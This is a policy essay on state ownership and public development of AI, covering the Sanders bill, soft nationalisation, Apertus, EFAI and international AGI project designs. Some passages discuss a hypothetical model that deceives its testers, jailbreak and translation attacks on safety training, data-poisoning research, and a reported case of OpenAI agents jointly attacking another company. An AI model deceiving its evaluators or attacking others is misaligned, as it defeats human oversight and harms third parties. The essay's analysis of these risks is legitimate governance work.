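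The research side would become something like the US national laboratories, publicly managed and overseen by Congress. The computing side, which runs finished models for users, would work like an electricity or water utility. Local or regional bodies would own it, it would serve the whole country, and regulators would decide how to balance its fees against the cost of new equipment.

Separating the laboratory that does the research from the utility that runs the models makes sense because they need different controls. Running a finished model for millions of users is fairly predictable, so a regulator can set prices and standards in advance, but nobody can write the same kind of rules for research whose results are unknown. The danger is that neither body could take responsibility for the decision to release a model. The laboratory could say that it only does research, and the utility could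 say that it only runs what it receives, so the plan would need to name someone who can refuse a release.

Schneier and Sanders expect cooperation to replace what they call duelling training runs, and they expect the government to limit training according to its cost and public benefit. A state that owned both companies could end the race between them, but not their race with Google, Meta or Chinese developers.

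### Control without shares

A state can also direct a company in which it owns no shares. *Soft nationalisation* is the usual name for control through contracts, security rules and government purchasing. A government that buys a lot of AI can make tests a condition of the purchase. A government can also decide which foreigners may buy a product, as the US Commerce Department does when it licenses sales of Nvidia's chips to China. It can require background checks for staff or guards for the computers that hold a model's weights. No single measure amounts to ownership, but a company that needs official permission for its sales, buildings and releases will take officials' requests seriously.

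The clearest example so far is what happened at OpenAI over the summer. Besides the delay to GPT-5.6, Altman says the company made "many changes" during talks with US officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). The government held no shares in OpenAI at the time.

The government also influenced Nvidia without holding a stake in it, although President Trump has since considered acquiring one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November the board said that it did not intend to bring him back, but six days later it did, after Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials used their informal influence to reverse a board's cautious decision, so such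 influence is not guaranteed to make a company more careful.

Soft nationalisation through a licensing law would be a form of public governance. A private conversation between a president and a chief executive is much harder for voters to judge than a law, because they may never learn what either side asked for.

### Where the proposals stand

The November 2026 elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This improves the prospects of an AI law but helps the Sanders bill less. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his. President Trump could then veto it, as McQue (2026) points out in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

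Senator Sanders has been emphasising other measures. In *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough*, he called for a moratorium on AI data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. He plans to reintroduce a bill for the pause and the ban in 2027, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, which relays a report by Axios. These measures would restrict dangerous development directly, without public ownership.

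A small stake without votes may have better prospects, because the president likes the idea. He said in June that a public stake "could be a beautiful thing", and later told *TIME* that he "might" invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. There is still no sign of a deal. OpenAI was not among the main government holdings that CBS News listed in December, and a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration. The Intel deal used money that Congress had already approved under the CHIPS Act, whereas a stake in an AI laboratory would probably need a new law. The incoming Democratic majority also plans to investigate the government's existing stakes.

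The condition for Schneier and Sanders's plan has not been met. Anthropic's shares rose in late November, and OpenAI has been seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*.

### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has just finished a model. The company's tests show that the model deceives its testers, but management wants to release it anyway, with extra monitoring. A two-month delay for further work would cost the company $20 billion in lost business. Releasing the model now would carry a 5% chance of a serious incident, which would cost the company $200 billion and other people $300 billion.

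An immediate release therefore costs the company $10 billion on average and everyone else $15 billion. A hold is the right decision for society because it avoids that $25 billion of expected harm at a cost of $20 billion. But shareholders bear the whole cost and avoid only $10 billion of the harm, so they lose $10 billion overall. A state that owns part of the company bears its share of that loss.

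| Form of control | Who can stop the release | What the state knows | What the state loses as shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake of 5% | Management only | What other investors know | $0.5 billion |
| Golden share | The state, if its veto covers releases | What the share's terms oblige the company to report | Nothing |
| Half the votes and half the board | The board, but a tie may leave the choice to management | What directors see, mostly reports by the company's staff | $5 billion |
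| Full ownership | The minister or agency in charge | Whatever it orders the laboratory to hand over | $10 billion |
| Soft nationalisation | Officials, if the company depends on them enough | What the company shares, or a contract requires | Nothing |

The passive stake is the worst of these for safety because it gives the state a small reason to want a model released and no way to prevent the release. A golden share gives the state no such reason, and lets it block a release if releases are among the decisions the share covers. US Steel's golden share can't serve as a template, since a steel company has nothing comparable to release.

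A bigger stake gives the state more power to stop the model but also makes stopping it more expensive for the state. How much that expense matters depends on how much weight the state gives to harm to other people. If it counts the full $15 billion, it will want a hold even when it owns the whole company. If it counts only a fifth of that, $3 billion, perhaps because most of the victims would be foreigners or because the incident would probably come after the next election, it will want a hold only if it owns less than 30%. A state with the half stake in the Sanders bill would then vote for release, and so would a full owner.

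The bill seems designed to address this problem. Commissioners own no shares, serve five-year terms and have a legal duty to public safety, which should make them take more of the harm into account. However, because the holder of the golden share has no money at stake, it may block models that are worth releasing. That hardly matters for safety alone, but the public would go without useful products.

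Getting reliable information may be the harder problem. If a model deceives testers, its test results are doubtful, so whoever decides on its release needs experts who can design better tests. Owning shares of any kind does not provide that expertise. The Sanders commission could hire such experts, but the bill gives it no right to test a model, so its directors would depend largely on what the company's staff chose to tell the board. A government that owned the whole company could send in its own examiners, but it would still have to know that there was something to look for, and the laboratory's leaders might want to release the model as much as private managers would.

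Of these forms of control, soft nationalisation is the one the US government has used to delay a frontier model, GPT-5.6. This shows that a government can delay a release without owning shares in the company, though it doesn't show that the decision was a good one.

### Sharing profits and preventing harm

Supporters of public shares usually make two arguments together. The first is that it is fair for the public to own part of the industry, because AI companies trained their models on books, art, code and conversations from millions of people, the wealth is going to very few, and many workers may lose their jobs. The second is that owners can block a company's decisions, and the public needs somebody with that power.

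One can accept either argument and reject the other. A fund with no votes would fully satisfy the argument for spreading the wealth, though it would pay out just as much if a company took reckless risks that succeeded. The argument for restraining the companies requires only a veto, with no dividends. The bill's findings also quote a proposal by Anthropic for a fund that would both "shape the sector's behavior" and spread the wealth, but such a fund would depend for its income on the companies it is supposed to restrain.

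If fairness is the goal, a tax is simpler. Axios reports that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, answered the 5% proposal with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Others have suggested a levy on AI companies' pre-tax income or on every token, the small unit of text that a model processes. In a June essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested funding a basic income with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. A tax does not wholly remove the conflict, because a treasury also collects more when companies earn more. But a government with many sources of revenue has less reason to worry about one company's share price.

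### What opponents say, and how far they are right

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the Sanders bill is "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". There is a serious argument behind the phrase: when the state owns part of a company, regulates it and buys from it, the company's success comes to depend on its relations with politicians. American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's seat on the board to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. Suppliers would start to ask who has the best relationship with the White House rather than the best product. Private directors might change their votes for fear of retribution.

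DeHaven compares the government to a referee who has a stake in the teams. The worry for AI safety is that an agency investigating a dangerous model would know that a harsh finding would cut the value of a public fund, perhaps one that pays every voter a dividend. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a post on the blog werd.io, similarly argues that the 5% offer would give the government a reason to stop the sector from losing value.

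The usual answer to the conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them is to give the two roles to different bodies, as Congress did in the 1970s when it split the Atomic Energy Commission into a promoter and a regulator. The Sanders bill partly does this by giving the shares to a separate commission, which must publish its votes every quarter. The bill also forbids the fund to rescue a failing company. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) nevertheless predicts that the government would make sure the companies never fail. This is plausible because the ban binds only the fund, and Congress could find the money elsewhere. Separation probably reduces the conflict without removing it, since the same president appoints the commissioners and most of the regulators.

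Sanders's fund would pay out 5% of its market value every year. His press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that value at $7 trillion, which would make the annual payout $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person. The payments must not require the sale of shares, so the money has to come from company dividends, and Sanders admits that many of the companies make no profit yet. Reason magazine sees a contradiction in the plan, because the fund depends on profit and directors who vote against profit will ruin it.

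"Contradiction" is too strong, because an owner can give up some profit without giving up all of it. In the example of the deceptive model, the hold costs a half-owner $5 billion, which would lower the yearly payment by $250 million, or less than a dollar for each American. Voters would barely notice one such delay, but they would notice a long pause across the whole industry, the kind that Sanders also wants, if share prices and their cheques fell by half. Alaska's payments fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 a year later, according to the bill's figures, which suggests that payments can vary without disaster, at least when people blame the price of oil. With AI, people could blame the commission that voted for the pause.

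**Political control of what models say.** A government-appointed director who can hold back a model for safety can also press for changes to its answers about an election. American Action Forum expects governments to use their stakes for political agendas, and Schneier and Sanders want public models to follow "democratic values", which the party in power would help to define. Trump has already ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so a president's interest in wording is a plausible concern.

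The limit of four commissioners from one party makes political misuse harder, as does the protection from dismissal, if the courts uphold it. But the leaders of the House and Senate majorities would draw up all the lists of candidates, and from January both leaders will be Democrats. A narrow veto over releases on stated safety grounds would be harder to misuse in this way than a general seat on the board. Full ownership would be the easiest to misuse, and the danger would grow if the government gathered all development into one project.

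Researchers at the leading companies earn a large part of their pay in shares. The Sanders bill would halve the fraction of the company that each existing share represents, and would double what each new employee share costs the other owners. Schneier and Sanders go further and propose civil-service pay, adding that anyone dissatisfied can leave. Some researchers would stay for the mission, particularly if the AI bubble had burst and nobody else was hiring. If private laboratories were still paying well, the state might acquire the computers but lose many of the staff, including those who know how to test a model for deception. Their new employers might be less careful and outside the state's reach.

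Buying OpenAI alone at $1.4 trillion would cost seven times the annual federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. The senator's bill avoids this cost by calling the transfer a tax. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property but not when it taxes, and the companies would certainly ask a court to decide which this is. The magazine *Reason* already calls it a seizure of property. The senator's press release also claims that the companies, not the government, will bear the loss if share prices fall. The government would have no purchase price to lose, but households that had come to rely on the payments would also lose money.

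Schneier and Sanders would keep the purchase price down by waiting for a collapse. That timing is bad for safety, because a company has the strongest reason to release a doubtful model early when it is running out of money, and under their plan it would still be privately owned when it made that decision.

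## Public laboratories that train their own models

A government that wants a say over AI can also train its own models, without buying a stake in a company. France, Switzerland and other countries have paid for such models since 2022. The models' test results are the most direct evidence on whether public developers build safer AI.

A public laboratory needs money, processors, data and staff, like a private one, but it gets much of this in kind. Governments own supercomputers for research and can give a laboratory time on them. Universities already pay the professors and doctoral students who do the work. The training text comes mostly from the public web, as it does for companies. Data about how people use the model is harder to get, because a public laboratory seldom has a popular product. The researchers who built the model usually decide whether to publish it.

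BLOOM, from 2022, was the first large model built this way. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers worked on it in a project called BigScience, which the AI company Hugging Face coordinated. French research agencies gave the project computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, where the model was trained on 384 processors for about three and a half months. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, or weights. BigScience published them, as it had planned from the start, under a licence that bans certain uses, such as spreading false information to harm people. The licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from ignoring it.

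### Apertus

Apertus, a Swiss model published in September 2025, took about 17 times as much computing to train as BLOOM. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. *Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), credits about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team. Most worked at these three institutions, and the rest came from other universities and a law firm.

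The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The supercomputing centre granted the project time on Alps, a machine with 10,752 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. Training the larger model took up to 4,096 of them and about 6 million processor-hours. Renting that time at an assumed $2 to $3 per processor-hour would have cost a company $12 million to $18 million, a small fraction of what a leading private model costs.

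The team trained both sizes on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. It was unusually strict about what it used. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to list the automated programs that may not copy their site. The team checked which sites had barred AI crawlers by January 2025 and removed those sites even from copies that others had made years earlier, before the owners objected. It also filtered out personal details and toxic text.

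A further measure keeps the model from reciting its training data. A language model normally learns by predicting every token of a text from the tokens before it. The Apertus team excluded 2% of the tokens from this prediction task so that the model would never be trained to reproduce a whole passage word for word. To test the method, the researchers planted passages from old books in the training data, some 128 times, and later gave the model the opening of each passage. It generally reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. The model reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages largely intact. These were famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear all over the web in slightly different layouts.

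Strict rules about data can lower a model's performance. In an experiment on an unfinished version of the smaller model, leaving out post-training data with restrictive licences lowered the average score on a set of tests from 0.443 to 0.417. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept this loss as necessary for responsible development. A company competing for customers would find it harder to accept.

The team published the weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the code, the tests and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. It also published its mistakes. A more compact number format made training about 26% faster until the model's error suddenly rose, and the team had to go back to an earlier version. The team also suspects that it changed the weights too little at each step. Although the laboratory has no shareholders, its schedule was too tight to try other settings.

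The three institutions released version 1.5 in July 2026. According to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), it accepts images and sound as well as text, and can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. According to IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*, it also reasons better and works better with outside tools. A Swiss cloud company that offers the model says it can now serve as the basis for AI agents. That makes safety more important, because an agent can carry out a harmful instruction as well as answer it.

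Some public bodies already use Apertus. The canton of Ticino translates confidential government documents with it, which keeps the text under the canton's control. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads in the first year, but also weaknesses on key tasks that keep the model from being more competitive. The developers learn little from downloads because they can't see what people do with their copies. The team has therefore arranged to receive feedback that users choose to share from Lumo, an AI assistant made by the Swiss technology company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, is a strategic partner of the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus.

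### The Swiss AI Charter

During post-training, a person or a program has to judge which of the model's answers are good. For most questions, the Apertus team used a ready-made reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. For controversial questions, where a good answer depends on a person's values, the team wrote its own standard, the Swiss AI Charter. Its 11 articles cover subjects such as accuracy, courtesy, preventing harm and keeping humans in control. The article on human control forbids the system from developing interests of its own, including self-preservation and power-seeking.

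The charter affects the model in several steps:

1. A classifier sorts the training questions, and labels about 73,000 of them controversial and 381,000 not.
2. Apertus and several other models write answers to each controversial question.
3. A judge, which is itself a language model, receives the whole charter, the question and one answer, and gives the answer a mark from 1 to 9.
4. Training makes Apertus more likely to produce answers like those with high marks.

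The judge was Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team told it to reply with only a number, without reasoning. Qwen also did the sorting in the first step, where it agreed with the labels of human volunteers 73% of the time. To check the judge, the team used Qwen itself to make good answers gradually worse, then compared the marks. In effect, a private company's model interpreted rules written by public institutions. If Qwen leaned one way on a political question, Apertus could have picked up the same slant.

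The charter probably had less influence on dangerous requests than its article on preventing harm suggests. The classifier treated technical questions with one correct answer as uncontroversial, and a request for help with a weapon is mostly technical. The reward model would then have scored the answers without using the charter.

The team also surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Excluding neutral replies, 97.3% of answers were in favor of chatbots following its principles. Few people would object to accuracy or harm prevention in the abstract, and respondents were judging a finished text, so the survey shows that they accepted the charter more than that they helped shape it. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to open the charter to wider public revision.

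### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the support of the European Commission. They want to set up a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for investors and needs too much computing for a university. The initiative has initial resources of more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl.

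A large private share of the funding does not necessarily give the private partners control. Part of the €800 million will be processor time and engineering help, and the partners have not published how much will be cash, according to Libnanews. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years. At an assumed €2 an hour, that would be worth €200 million a year, compared with an average of €160 million from the private partners.

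The states plan to hold their stake in the laboratory through a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form that lets EU countries run digital infrastructure projects jointly. The consortium will also pool the public computing time. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help pick the laboratory's leaders and first research topics.

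This arrangement combines public ownership with scientific independence. Ministers could not easily order the laboratory to favour a national company or rush out a model before an election. But if the scientists also decide on releases, nobody who answers to voters will normally review a model before it is released. Libnanews reports that the founders have not yet settled the licences for models and weights. They are still setting up the consortium and the laboratory, so a veto over dangerous releases would be easiest to write into the statutes now.

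How much a veto would matter depends on what the laboratory builds. EFAI's announced topics are mostly not chatbots: they include models that predict how a physical scene will change, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. In March, MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* described what seems to be the same laboratory under an earlier name, with plans that included AI agents. Work on agents would bring the laboratory closest to the problems that private developers had in 2026.

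The EU is also supporting a large model through a competition, which the Commission opened in February (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). A consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, won in June. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that the competition called for more than 400 billion parameters, and that EUROPA's model will cover all 24 official EU languages and be openly available. The prize is up to 2.5% of the EU supercomputer network's capacity for one year, according to *Sovereign Compute* (aicentral), a commentator's newsletter. A prize lets the public set conditions in advance, but when the year ends, the company keeps most of the people who learned how to train the model.

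### The Genesis Mission

The United States divides the work differently. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in one platform, where researchers can train specialised scientific models and use AI agents to run experiments. In December, two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, agreed to take part.

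Private partners help build a public laboratory in EFAI. In the Genesis Mission, public laboratories supply data, facilities and difficult scientific problems, while companies supply chips and general-purpose models. Government scientists will gain early experience with strong models, and the government, as an important customer, can ask for better safeguards. But the companies still decide which frontier models to train and when to release them.

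### How large a model EFAI could train

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million processor-hours a year equal about 11,400 processors that never stop. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total for one year is

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Here is how that compares with other training runs:

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Apertus |
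|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.06 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters (2025) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| EFAI's public hours, one year | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 21 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 74 |

The Apertus figure comes from the team that built the model. BLOOM's is based on the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, and on the roughly 366 billion tokens it was trained on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

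Even if EFAI spent a whole year's public hours on one model, it would use less than a third of the computing that went into Grok 4. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and EFAI doesn't expect to start work until the second quarter of 2027.

The assumed speed could be too high or too low. Apertus's processors averaged about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and at that rate EFAI's total would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Newer chips can work more than twice as fast as those in Alps. Finland, for example, will host LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer with AMD's next generation of chips, in the second half of 2027, according to HotHardware's *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*. The states have not yet named the machines that EFAI would use. The private partners' processor time would add to the total.

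Other practical limits would shrink the largest model. A research laboratory divides its computing time among many experiments. If a quarter of that time went to the largest run, the run would use about five times as much computing as Apertus and 7% as much as Grok 4. The processors also have to exchange data constantly during training, so eleven thousand of them in one building are much more useful than the same number spread over seven countries. Libnanews also raises this problem.

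Public developers have been falling further behind private ones in the computing they use to train models. Google's PaLM, announced three months before BLOOM, took six to seven times as much computing as BLOOM. Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, took about 74 times as much as Apertus. Better methods can make up some of the difference. The Apertus team's changes let a small test model reach the same error with 30–40% fewer tokens, but that is equivalent to having only about one and a half times as much computing, and private laboratories improve their methods too.

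### What the safety tests found

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus and other models on HarmBench, a standard set of requests for harmful material on subjects such as biological weapons, cybercrime and harassment. The score is the share of requests that the model fulfils, so lower is better. Some requests are plain, while others use jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's training. The last column of this table comes from a different test, ToxiGen, which measures how often a model recognises veiled hate speech, so higher is better.

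| Model | Developer | Plain harmful requests fulfilled | Fulfilled with jailbreaks | Veiled hate speech recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 10.3% | 36.2% | 70.3% |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | Publicly funded European consortium | 5.3% | 8.5% | 82.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute, a private non-profit | 9.7% | 25.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 24.7% | 41.6% | 87.4% |
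| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 13.1% | 10.1% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.1% | 53.5% | 86.3% |

Apertus did well on plain requests, with a lower score than any of the three commercial models in the table. It was about as vulnerable to jailbreaks as Llama and far more vulnerable than Qwen. It was the worst of the six at recognising hate speech.

The team chose not to train Apertus to resist jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can remove such training. It left that protection to whoever turns the model into a product. This makes sense for attackers with technical skill, but it is less convincing for ordinary misuse, since most people who use Apertus through somebody else's website could not retrain a model. The only safeguards against their misuse would be those the website's operator had added, and a small town council or newsroom may not know how to add any.

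Most safety tests use English, and attackers can sometimes get past a model's safety training by translating their request. On LinguaSafe, a test in 12 languages, the larger Apertus model's score for "harm and misuse" stayed between 40.6 and 42.4 in every language, where lower is better. Across all categories, its scores ranged from 38 to 58, compared with 21 to 45 for the other open-weight models the test's creators evaluated. The creators calculated their scores somewhat differently, so the comparison suggests that Apertus is less safe than those models but doesn't establish it.

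The team also tested the model by hand for dangerous answers, including on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and found nothing it thought justified a delay. All of these results come from the developers, who were in effect deciding whether to hold back their own work. They published their tests, so outsiders can repeat them, and set up a public page for reporting bad answers.

Whether a developer was public or private barely predicted its model's score on HarmBench as a whole. Among the public models, a smaller EuroLLM model fulfilled 6% of the requests, Salamandra (from Barcelona's public supercomputing centre) 15%, the larger Apertus model 32% and Teuken (from a publicly funded German project) 45%. Commercial models in the same comparison ranged from 11% for a Qwen model to 49% for a Gemma model.

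Even a clear difference between the groups would have been hard to interpret. A model can score well on HarmBench because it refuses harmful requests or because it lacks the ability to fulfil them. Several of the public models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so some of their good results may reflect a lack of ability. The same score also implies less danger in a less capable model, since a vague and faulty answer about a toxin does much less harm than a correct one.

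The developers also differed in how much safety training they did and how. Apertus's main set of about four million post-training examples included some 47,000, or about 1%, from a collection for general chat and safety. Either a company or a public laboratory could choose that proportion, or one ten times as high. Apertus is also not a purely public model, because Llama and Qwen models generated many of the answers it was trained on and Qwen graded some of them. A fair experiment would give a public team and a private team the same base model and budget, then compare the resulting models.

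No test of a finished model can show how its developer behaves when the right decision would hurt its own interests. Publishing Apertus was an easy decision because the model was far from the frontier and no investors were waiting for it. The decision to publish BLOOM was also easy.

### Can a laboratory behind the frontier make AI safer?

Some safety research requires control over a model's training from the beginning. The Apertus team could measure memorisation precisely, because it had planted the test passages and knew how often each one appeared in the training data. It also planted material for research on data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts harmful text into a model's training data. An outsider can't add such an experiment to a company's model after it has been trained. A company could run it, but might have little reason to publish an embarrassing result. A public laboratory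 can do this work well without being at the frontier, and every developer can use what it learns.

The objection is that some dangers appear only in very capable models. A model only as capable as Apertus may not help researchers study how hundreds of agents come to attack another company together, as OpenAI's did in July. Researchers can test a safeguard cheaply on a small model, but for now they have to persuade a company to check that it still works on a large one. EFAI's processors would narrow the gap between public models and companies' models but not close it.

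Public laboratories also train experts, and advocates of public AI hope these experts will help governments regulate and buy AI. Apertus partly supports this hope. Its engineers traced slowdowns to faulty processor drivers, fixed a bug that crashed whole machines and kept thousands of processors running together for months. A regulator who doubted a company's account of a training run could learn a lot from them. They have less practice in the skills that matter most for safety, since they left jailbreak resistance to others and used a judge model from Alibaba. Those skills would be quicker to develop than a supercomputer would be to build, so a government that wanted its laboratory to contribute to safety could start by developing them.

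The most ambitious claim is that a public model sets a standard that private companies have to match. Apertus makes this plausible for openness. A canton that buys software can now ask a company why it won't reveal its training data when a Swiss university has done so. The company can answer that its model is much better, and many customers will accept that. Governments could still make openness a condition of public contracts. But a standard for openness does not stop misuse, and Apertus has not set a standard for resistance to jailbreaks that Alibaba would have to match.

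A stronger public laboratory would create risks that a weak one doesn't. Publishing the weights of Apertus adds little danger, because a criminal can download a more capable model from a Chinese company. A laboratory with 20 times the computing power could not rely on that argument. EFAI has nevertheless committed itself to open science before knowing what it will find. Open science need not mean publishing every set of weights, but a laboratory that has promised openness to seven governments would find exceptions awkward.

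The same goes for competition. In most versions of the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, an additional team made disaster more likely. A laboratory as far behind as the Swiss one doesn't add to that risk, because it puts no pressure on the leaders, but it also has little influence over them. A public laboratory close enough to force companies to match its safety practices would also be close enough to make them hurry. Proposals for a single large laboratory modelled on CERN or Airbus would pool many countries' money to gain that influence, and the most far-reaching of them would also end the race.

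## One national or international project in place of many companies

Several plans would replace the competing AI companies with one large project, run by one government or by several together. Most aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Some would go on to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The argument that a single project would be safer has four premises:

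1. With fewer developers, there is less of a race.
2. One set of safety rules covers all of the most dangerous work.
3. The best researchers work together and have most of the chips.
4. One project can guard its weights better than several companies can.

They hold only for a project that really replaces its rivals, and some of the best-known plans would not do that.

### Five public designs and a private one

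| Design | Who owns it | Who decides | Where the weights are | What keeps outsiders from racing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AI | One government | The head of government and a few appointees | Guarded government sites | The law at home; abroad, export controls and the project's lead |
| CERN for AI | Member states | No rule announced | Presumably the research centre | Nothing |
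| Airbus for AI | Several governments and private partners | No rule announced | No rule announced | Nothing, since it exists to compete |
| Intelsat for AGI | Mostly governments, in proportion to investment | The US on most matters, a larger majority on major ones | Encrypted, with a part in each founding country | A ban on large training runs by members, and a trade cut-off for others |
| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | The US, after consulting the others | One guarded US site, later also licensed bodies abroad | The newest chips go to the project first |
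| Open Global Investment | Private and public shareholders worldwide | The company, within the host country's law | The company's data centres, perhaps in several countries | Nothing, unless governments license only one company |

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a commission that advised the US Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project and win the race to AGI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that Britain and Canada gave the original project research and scientists but had no part in the decisions and could not get access to the bomb after the war.

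CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share the cost of particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. The physicist Giorgio Parisi has written a manifesto for a "CERN for AI", and Italy's Democratic Party supports it. In *CERN per l’IA, Bonaldi*, an interview in Il Riformista, the party's head of innovation calls for an independent public centre with €700 million to €1 billion a year at first. She says participating countries, perhaps including Britain and Switzerland, would pay for it, but she doesn't answer the interviewer's question about who should govern it. The newspaper also cites a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, which proposes concentrating money, infrastructure and research to overcome Europe's fragmentation.

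A centre of that size could do useful public research, as the European Future AI Initiative hopes to, but it could not take over from the companies. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the computers for a leading training run in 2030 might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes an international laboratory for countries such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU. The model is Airbus, which European governments set up in the 1960s because no single European company could match Boeing. Airbus succeeded by becoming a strong competitor. An AI laboratory that succeeded in the same way would add a competitor to the AI race, so the argument for having fewer competitors counts against the proposal.

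**Intelsat for AGI.** Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation that built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the bomb project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. MacAskill gives a detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026).

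Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the chip supply. The US would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the project's rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy non-voting shares. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work, and might make its training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

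A simple majority would settle most questions, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The second requirement limits the US more, because the US could meet the first alone if companies bought the whole 23%. Only 77% of the shares would then carry votes, and the American 52% would be just over two-thirds of those. But any four of the nine founders could still block a deployment, because the other five would fall short of two-thirds.

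The draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include starting or stopping a training run, which may matter more for loss of control than the release date. The members would have to approve a general scaling policy by a two-thirds vote, but within that policy Washington could start or stop a run on its own.

Members would promise not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. Non-members that kept to the same limit would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused the limit would lose all trade in AI. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the original Intelsat had no such power over non-members, and that the Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik.

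Belfield models the allied partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which the US led and its allies helped pay for. The partners would build one training cluster in the United States. Belfield expects the project to be safer partly because it would include several decision-makers, but thinks the US government would probably consult its allies and then decide, without giving them a vote. An ally that disagreed could leave, but that would worry the US government only if the ally supplied something the project needed, such as the Dutch machines that chipmakers depend on.

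Private companies would be legally allowed to train frontier models, but the project would get the newest chips first, and perhaps later all of them. Companies could train smaller models or adapt the project's.

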